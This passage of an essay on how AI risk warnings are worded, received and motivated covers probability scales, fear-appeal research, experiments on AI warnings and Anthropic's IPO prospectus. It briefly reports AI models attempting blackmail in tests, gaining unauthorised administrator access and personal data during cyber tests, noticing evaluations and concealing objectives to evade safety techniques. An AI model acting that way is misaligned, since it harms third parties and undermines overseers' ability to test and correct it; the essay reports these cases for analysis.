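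Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought his table gave language a bogus precision. Their one strong argument, he admitted, was that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed intelligence staff and found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

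Later research on climate reports supports the poets' argument about readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives each of its probability words a numerical range. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study that tested these words in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In every sample, their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, although one group could consult the IPCC's conversion table. A second group, which saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", gave answers closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms.

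If people read AI warnings in the same way, a developer that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" will worry them more than it intends, and one that calls a fault "very likely" will worry them less than it intends. Adding the number would reduce both errors, but a number can still be wrong or imprecise. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was more informative than "a serious possibility" would have been, but it is a personal judgement about an event with no track record, and it could mean 11% or 60%.

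### Fixed scales and their limits

American intelligence agencies now have their own official scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is usually called ICD 203. The table compares this scale with Kent's and the one in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*. Where the three use different words for the same step, the table gives the closest match.

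| Term | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | No separate step | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No separate step | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

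An American intelligence analyst would call the 15% risk to hospitals "very unlikely", a climate scientist would call it "unlikely", and it falls into a gap in Kent's table. The IPCC can also correctly call a 95% chance "likely", because its ranges overlap. A fixed scale therefore helps only readers who know which one the writer is using. If AI developers and test institutes adopted different scales, they could confuse each other's readers.

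The IPCC's ranges may not match ordinary usage either. Budescu and colleagues asked Americans what the words meant to them in daily life and based new ranges on the answers. They then checked both sets of ranges against how British and Australian participants had interpreted the IPCC's sentences. About 40% of those interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. This is a clear improvement, but most interpretations still fell outside the new ranges.

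ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the estimated chance that an event will happen, and confidence is how good the analyst thinks the evidence for that estimate is. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can have high confidence in a 50% chance of heads, while someone guessing whether a secret AI model is dangerous might also say 50%, but with low confidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may take "high confidence" to mean that the event is very likely. Analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain and name developments that would change their estimate.

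The National Intelligence University (NIU) traces these rules to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. That estimate had used confidence language without explaining it. But an opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts seldom consult the scale because it is restrictive and cumbersome, and that a customer often only needs to know that something is likely.

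Likelihood scales leave out how bad an event would be, which is a more serious problem for AI warnings. A 12% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely" under ICD 203, but readers could easily take that to mean they can ignore it. A warning about a rare disaster therefore has to state separately how likely the disaster is and how much damage it would do.

### Fear and feasible action

Many AI warnings are frightening. Health researchers have long studied fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to get people to protect themselves from it. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn against whoever is frightening them, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

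A widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, tries to explain when this happens. As *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes the model, a frightened person can control the danger by taking a protective step, or control the fear by resisting the message. A person who sees a step that would work has reason to take it, but if they see none, they can still feel better by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

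The best-known summary of the evidence is a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* reports that the meta-analysis concluded fear appeals work, but cautions that they may be more likely to backfire if people think they cannot follow the advice. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, fear appeals also seem to work better when they recommend a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they ask for a lasting change of habits.

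Researchers still disagree about how large this effect is. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which some scholars hold that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. In one vaccination experiment, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about preventing infectious disease worked better when they described the benefits of acting rather than the losses from not acting.

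Changing what people do is harder than changing their opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. The only study that measured behaviour found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

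If these findings carry over to AI, the same frightening sentence should work better on a network administrator than on the general public. The administrator can install an update or replace old encryption, but someone who reads that AI may end humanity has no obvious step to take. This partly supports Forlini's complaint that Jacob Coxon did not say what people should do about his warning. An easy remedy would probably have made the warning more persuasive, whether or not the danger was real.

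### Experiments on AI warnings

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

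The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, the rating rose by 0.11, a change small enough to be chance. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

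This is good evidence against the idea that a few headlines crowd out other worries in a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about governments, where officials have limited time and money, and work on one danger can displace work on another. The capability question also mixed two of the claims a warning makes, because it asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions.

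Critics also object to language that makes AI sound human. Readers might blame different parties depending on whether a writer says that a model decided to attack a network or that testers told it to. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such language by giving people seven or eight pages of articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. One version described "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis covered 815 Americans, including 97 who instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

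The human-like wording had little or no effect on whether readers held the user, the developer or the AI responsible for harm, or on how much they feared losing control of AI. The articles about catastrophe had a clearer effect. Hou and colleagues measured it with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is an effect with how likely they are if there is none. The factor was 147,324 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. The second result is less secure because the questions about testing changed between the surveys before and after the reading. Even among readers of these articles, the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive. The experiment suggests that the content of a text matters more than its style over a single sitting, though years of exposure to human-like language could still have an effect.

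A more detailed warning is not always more persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned people about AI's power to persuade before they encountered its political arguments. A general warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 3.2 points and a specific one by 3.5, but the margins of error are wide enough that either could be more effective. Naming a mechanism may matter more for a warning's accuracy than for its persuasiveness, because an expert can check the mechanism.

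Campaigners have studied which dangers move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages with 1,063 respondents and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect with dangers outside their experience. The consultancy Engagious gave similar advice in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), based on focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women. It recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then describing recent incidents, and finally turning to catastrophe.

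This advice is about persuasion, and following it can make people's beliefs less accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". They also acknowledge that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so these stories may lead audiences to overestimate the danger. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that want stronger AI policy and count public demand for it as success. Extinction messages persuade poorly, but that is no evidence that extinction is unlikely.

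*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how much a sympathetic audience's views changed during an evening event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written. Greg Kestin of Harvard then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked attendees for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

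The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because respondents chose from seven wide ranges. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. People who had heard only a little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates, and as a group they also became more confident. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

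These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their estimates before it started were already far above 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The results show that the event persuaded some of its audience, but not whether 70% is a better estimate than 50%. The experts' reluctance to change their estimates is too weak as evidence to settle that question.

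### Who gives the warning

The same warning may have a different effect depending on who issues it. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted disaster warnings from the government more than those from an AI system. When both gave the same warning, trust and willingness to take precautions rose further. When the two disagreed, people tended to follow the more serious warning.

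Agreement between sources can therefore persuade people more than it should. The four companies' matching messages about encryption, for example, may well have sounded like four separate warnings.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, set up a more direct test for AI. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to an AI company, a government, scientists, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. They then rated how credible it was and how much they feared AI. If people suspect AI companies of advertising, they should find a company's warning less credible than the same warning from scientists. Zhang has released the raw data without any findings.

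Unlike the public, officials often know who is sending a warning, and they have to weigh it against many other claims on their time. After a disaster, people commonly say that officials had good warnings and ignored them. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treat this as a problem of persuasion. They ask when a warning gets policymakers to pay attention, change their attitudes and act, which are three separate steps.

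*Warning about War* (2019) compares warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It challenges accounts that mainly blame officials for being unreceptive or lacking political will. Whether a warning persuades also depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer distinguishes insiders, such as diplomats and intelligence analysts, from outsiders, such as foreign correspondents and charity workers. He asks whether people exaggerate how good the warnings were and underestimate how hard it was to know whom to believe.

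Hindsight makes officials who doubted a warning look worse than they were, because after a disaster people will forget the false warnings and remember the correct one. Even a fairly informative source can be wrong more often than right, so an official can reasonably doubt one of its warnings.

Two AI warnings from 2026 fit this account. Coxon, who was outside government, reached a huge audience, while the AI Security Institute's directors got their own prime minister to act. The directors were closer to the person they wanted to persuade, but they also wrote two months after Coxon's warning and had test results to cite, so the source may not explain the difference.

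Meyer argues that better-worded warnings would make preventive action more likely and make it easier to hold officials to account for rejecting a trustworthy one. A health minister who received only the first of the three hospital advisories could later say it was too vague to act on. After receiving the third, the minister would have to explain why nobody installed the update.

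## Why developers warn about their own products

Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, but some AI developers warn about their own products. People explain this in three ways. The developers say they believe the danger is real and want others to prepare for it. Critics suggest that the warnings are meant to appeal to investors and customers by making the product sound powerful and the company responsible. Critics also suspect that developers want to influence regulation. A company that convinces a government that AI is dangerous may get to help write the rules, and it can ask for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

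### What each motive predicts

Nobody outside a company can observe its motives, but each motive predicts something about the company's warnings.

| | Sincere concern | Appeal to investors and customers | Influence over regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Includes findings that embarrass the company | Stresses the product's power and the company's skill at controlling it | Comes with a proposed rule that suits the company |
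| Audience | Much the same message for everyone, including investors | Softer wherever the danger might put buyers off | Mainly officials and legislators |
| Cost | The company accepts lost sales | Warnings stop once they lose the company money | The company accepts costs that fall harder on its rivals |
| Consistency | Changes with the evidence | Changes with the need for money or customers | Changes with the laws under discussion |

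Many warnings are consistent with all three motives. A launch post about a model's hacking ability could come from a worried company, a boastful one or one that wants a licensing law. The motives can also coincide. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that business customers want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, a sincere company and a greedy one will often do the same thing, and observers can tell them apart only when safety loses money.

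All three explanations can be partly true of the same company. Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, could have researchers who are sincerely worried and marketing staff who choose which worries to publicise.

A receiver who is unsure of the developer's motive can still learn something from a warning. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be sincere or to just want attention. A sincere developer warns in 80% of dangerous situations and 20% of harmless ones, while one that wants attention warns in 80% of both. On average, developers warn in 80% of dangerous situations and 50% of harmless ones, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. A receiver who thought danger was 10% likely should raise that to 15% after a warning, compared with 31% if the developer were certainly sincere.

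### The accusers and the companies' replies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering". As Daily Sabah reports, he argues that the company pushes for regulation with the hidden goal of sidelining its competitors, and the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes rules for its own benefit.

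Regulatory capture can work through fixed costs. If a new law required every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing, that would take about 0.14% of the revenue of Anthropic, which earned about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. It would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A law that exempted small companies would favor them instead, so the charge of regulatory capture depends on the details of the rules a company supports. A general call for regulation is poor evidence for or against the charge.

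Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, makes the charge more specific. Anthropic sells access to its models but doesn't release their weights, and Wilcox argues that it most fears open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He complains that Anthropic has cast suspicion on such models, lobbied for limits on chip exports to China and hired former Biden administration officials while Amodei warned that future AI might exterminate humanity. These actions are good evidence that Anthropic wants influence in Washington, but a sincerely worried company would want it too.

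Wilcox also mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, and concludes that a company with such a record has no business lecturing America about responsible AI. But Anthropic published that figure itself, in the model's system card. We would expect a company that is sincerely concerned about AI risk to publish embarrassing results, though a company that wants attention might do so too, since the blackmail story became famous.

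Other critics see the warnings as an appeal to investors. In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had filed preliminary papers for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic and critic of AI hype, said their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", intended to address a public backlash against AI.

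The Associated Press reported more criticism in September 2026, in an article the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to win over investors before their share sales and the American midterm elections. He said they were also building "a wall or a moat". In his account, smaller developers will struggle to get money and computing power, even without a new law, if investors, chipmakers and cloud companies come to see the largest developers as the safest bet.

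*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes an academic version of the investor argument. "Deep hype" concerns the transformation of civilisation at some undefined future date, so nobody can check it now, and it can attract investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which collapses when a product disappoints. The paper argues that warnings of existential risk contribute to deep hype by presenting company founders and investors as guardians of humanity who have a duty to take extreme risks. This argument fits warnings about distant superintelligence better than warnings about hacking, which a government laboratory can test within weeks. The paper also claims that the industry treats regulation as obsolete, whereas Sacks complains that Anthropic wants too much of it.

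Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects to the subject of the warnings. She says the real danger is present job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. These objections don't depend on the companies being insincere, because a sincere warning can also crowd out other subjects.

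Some former insiders think the companies want too little oversight. Conrad Stosz, who previously led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests advanced models, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency. Instead, they promised to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, which evaluates models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how such audits work. Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, said there were no universal standards for testing AI, unlike in aviation or finance. A company that chooses its own evaluator may therefore also influence the standard its models have to meet.

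Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, believes the danger is real but distrusts developers' warnings about it. He said they were a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up".

The companies deny that their concern is new or only talk. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. Since 2023, OpenAI has proposed an international AI authority modelled on the United Nations nuclear watchdog. These calls came well before the planned share sales, so the sales cannot fully explain them, but both companies were raising private money throughout. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. This is a better reply because a pause sets a company back, though outsiders do not know by how much. OpenAI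 representatives also said that companies need independent audits if the government will not regulate.

Sacks expects the warnings to bring in heavy regulation and Kokotajlo expects them to prevent it, so they can hardly both be right about the effect. Both could be right about the motive if the companies want light rules of their own design. If so, we would expect the companies to welcome auditors they choose and resist an agency that could block a release. It would be hard to accuse a company of seeking regulatory capture if it accepted such an agency and delayed a profitable model when told to.

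### Whether a gain makes a warning false

A company that gains from a warning may still be right, and so may its accusers. As a venture capitalist, Sacks may profit from light regulation of AI, but that does not refute what he says about Anthropic.

The philosophical literature has examined a related argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and an editorial in *Nature*. It has two premises:

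1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. Even if both premises are true, they don't establish whether AI could cause a catastrophe. To infer that a warning is false because the company gains from it, an accuser would need a further premise, for instance that companies give profitable warnings only when there is no danger. None of the critics quoted above has shown this.

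Swoboda and colleagues doubt the premises too. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also argue that executives in many industries have long used their power and resources to dominate policy debates, and that those in tobacco and energy did so while playing risks down. Frightening politicians would be a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation, since they may respond by regulating more.

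The comparison with tobacco is less reassuring than it seems, because describing an AI model as dangerous can help sell it, which is not true of cigarettes. An AI company could therefore exaggerate a risk to protect its sales, just as tobacco companies hid one to protect theirs.

The paper disputes the second premise, arguing that attention to one issue does not always reduce attention to another. It cites California's laws on deepfakes and steady or growing interest in AI ethics, but concedes that some distraction is possible. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines support the paper's argument for individual readers.

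Some of this evidence is out of date. Swoboda and colleagues saw little sign in 2024 that companies consistently steered discussion towards future risks, and gave the example of Google's chief executive responding to complaints about biased images. By September 2026, the heads of AI companies were describing alarming scenarios in essays and in speeches to the United Nations. One of the paper's contributors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, and so has an interest in the debate too. Neither problem affects the logical point that a warning can benefit a company without being false.

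### Counting words about risk

How much a company talks about risk is easier to measure than why it does so. In June 2026 the Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in texts from Anthropic and OpenAI, including official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic used 5 such words in every 1,000 that year, and OpenAI used 0.6.

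A gap this large is good evidence that the two companies presented themselves differently. It also corrects the common view that all the developers issue warnings together. If warnings were simply good business, OpenAI would have had much the same reason as Anthropic to issue them. A defender of the marketing explanation could answer that the companies were selling to different customers and that safety was Anthropic's brand.

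But a word count cannot distinguish a warning from a reassurance. Two of the seven words in "We see little risk and oppose regulation" would count. The rate also depends on what else a company publishes. A company that uses 500 words about risk in 100,000 words of text has a rate of 5 per 1,000, but if it published the same 500 in 830,000 words of text, mostly about new products, its rate would be 0.6.

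The count also cannot show whether the warnings were true or sincere, because any of the three motives would produce a high rate. Separate counts for different periods and audiences would be more useful. Some technologists blamed Anthropic's repeated warnings for the June order that barred foreign nationals from its newest models, and Fortune (2026) wrote that investors had to consider whether the company's valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off its main product overnight. After that, a company that warned only to attract money should have warned less often, while a sincerely concerned company should have kept warning at the same rate unless the evidence of danger changed.

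### A warning under legal liability

The State of AI argued in September 2026 that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because the subject set the company apart from its competitors. Statements in a prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who may buy its shares, carry legal risk. The company's officers and directors sign it and can be sued if it misleads investors. Anthropic had announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, and it made the prospectus public on October 26.

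Risk factors take up 93 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, or 28% of the document. The share was about 14% for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and so faces some of the same risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus used about 80 pages for risks and 48 to describe the business. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Few people see quantum computers as a threat to humanity's survival, so a long risk section does not necessarily mean that a company's product is unusually dangerous.

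Securities law encourages companies to list many risks in a prospectus. Investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out something important, but they don't sue because a listed risk never occurred. Suppose that an extra paragraph costs $5,000 in lawyers' fees, and that leaving it out would cost $100 million in court if the harm occurred. The paragraph is then worth including if the chance of harm is above 1 in 20,000, so a reader can infer very little from it about how likely the company thinks the harm is. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly list a wide range of risks.

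Anthropic's prospectus probably warns about extinction because the company's leaders had already discussed the subject in public. Fear of lawsuits does not fully explain the warning, because extinction would leave nobody to sue. But if the prospectus had ignored the subject, investors who lost money after a smaller AI disaster could have quoted Amodei's own words in court. The earlier statements made the sentence about existential risk hard to leave out, so it is not an independent second warning.

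Warning about AI risks can also create legal risk for a developer. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Someone harmed by a Claude model could use an old essay to argue that the company knew of the danger. Developers therefore risk a little more by issuing warnings than by making statements that have no consequences for them, and the risk is greatest when the danger is real.

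### How other companies report AI risks

The annual reports of public companies (10-K filings) give a baseline for judging Anthropic's candour. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 American companies, for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, while 7% did the reverse. Many of these companies may have listed AI to protect themselves because it had become a fashionable risk to name.

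The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. On average, a company wrote 11 sentences about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, 8 about competition, and 5 about risks to society, a category that includes fraud, bias and cyberattacks. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, environmental damage or jobs lost to AI. The largest technology firms tended to blame harm on others who might misuse their models and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. Companies in every group commonly used vague, standard phrases.

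Earlier research on climate and cybersecurity found a similar pattern. Companies played these risks down until regulators demanded more disclosure. Their disclosures then got longer, though scholars disagree about whether they got better. Companies face legal penalties more reliably for omitting a risk than for describing it vaguely, so they tend to list many risks and say little about each.

By this standard Anthropic was frank. It told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information.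 Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so the law may have pushed Anthropic to include these incidents. It gives the company less reason to volunteer doubts about whether its safety tests work, but the prospectus contains those too. Anthropic wrote that models may notice when it is testing them, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company also admitted that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

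### Frank or muted?

The prospectus seems milder than what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus's main sentence on extinction in full. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", makes the danger conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards, and names highly autonomous AI as a particular concern. The table compares it with three public statements.

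| Statement | What could happen | Stated chance | Stated time | Who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's public estimate | AI destroys humanity | 10–25% | None | Amodei |
| Amodei's warning, September 2026 | AI leads a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet | None | Within 6 to 12 months | Amodei |
| Evan Hubinger's estimate, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Within a decade | Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" it is possible |
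| Prospectus | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | None | None | Unnamed people inside and outside Anthropic |

The prospectus uses a passive verb, which leaves out that one of the concerned people is Amodei, the chief executive. Readers who don't know this might attribute the concern to junior researchers. The conditions soften the sentence further by suggesting that appropriate safeguards exist and that a careful company would use them. But Hubinger had written a few weeks earlier that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

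Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concludes that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". He objects that the passages on existential risk are brief and always in the passive voice, that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as routine, and that it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mills, by contrast, calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk", since Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that AI's capabilities could outpace its safety.

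Mills compares the prospectus with what other companies write, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic believes, so their judgements conflict less than they seem to. The prospectus is frank about incidents and the limits of testing but muted about extinction.

Chakravorti also complains that the prospectus covers only AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders. He has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, and finds that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing skills. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is supposed to cover risks to investors, so leaving out other risks is not good evidence that Anthropic is indifferent to them. Some harms to outsiders still appear because they could lead to lawsuits or new laws.

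The softer wording is consistent with Anthropic adjusting its warnings to suit investors, but a cautious lawyer would probably have softened it too. An extinction warning is also unlikely to lower the share price much. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Shares in a supermarket chain would be worthless too, so the risk of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer them to Anthropic's.

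Anthropic's statements to investors about the cost of safety are a better test, because safety spending and delayed products reduce profits whether or not a catastrophe happens. In its draft prospectus, the company called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but gave no figure for its cost. It said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the prospectus may please shareholders but leaves them poorly prepared for a costly delay.

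Anthropic also uses safety as a selling point elsewhere in the prospectus. According to Boston 25 News, the founders wrote in their letter to shareholders that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and the company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that Anthropic claimed a "different approach from that of a typical company". If developers issue warnings to appeal to investors, we would expect them to present their product as powerful and themselves as uniquely careful, as Anthropic does here.

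The evidence gives less support to the accusation that developers are seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. By then it was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes a report that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. If Anthropic's warnings were an attempt to win over the federal government, they had failed badly, and persisting with them looks more like conviction. But the company may have hoped for friendlier politicians after the midterm elections, and it might have lost customers if it had given up its reputation for caution.

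Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion by Wilcox's account. The company must now file annual reports like those that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied. If its warnings follow the evidence, the risk section should change noticeably as the company's models and test results change, but if they are mainly legal protection, the same sentences should reappear every year with a few additions.

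## Choosing the moment to warn

The timing of a developer's warning can change its effect even if the wording stays the same. Investors and legislators have time to check a warning issued months before they make a decision, but not one issued in the last week. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI often point to timing, because both companies issued warnings while preparing to sell shares. Whether a convenient date counts against a warning depends on when honest and dishonest senders would each have spoken.

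### Why unsound warnings tend to come late

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) uses a model to explain why so many scandals break just before elections. A sender has information that is either sound and will survive investigation, or unsound and may not. Only the sender knows which. The receiver must decide by a deadline, and the sender wants to be believed on that day. The sender gets the information at a random time that nobody else can observe, and can release it at once, later or never. Public scrutiny begins when the information is released and lasts until the deadline.

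Both kinds of sender want to look credible, but scrutiny helps only the one with sound information. Suppose that half of all warnings are sound. Investigators expose an unsound warning with a probability of 60% if they have three months, but only 10% if they have a week, and they never discredit a sound one by mistake. If s is the share of warnings that are sound and e is the probability of exposure, then:

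P(sound | not exposed) = s / [s + (1 − s) × (1 − e)]

A warning that survives three months has a probability of being sound of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. For one that survives a week, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53%, which is hardly above the 50% starting probability.

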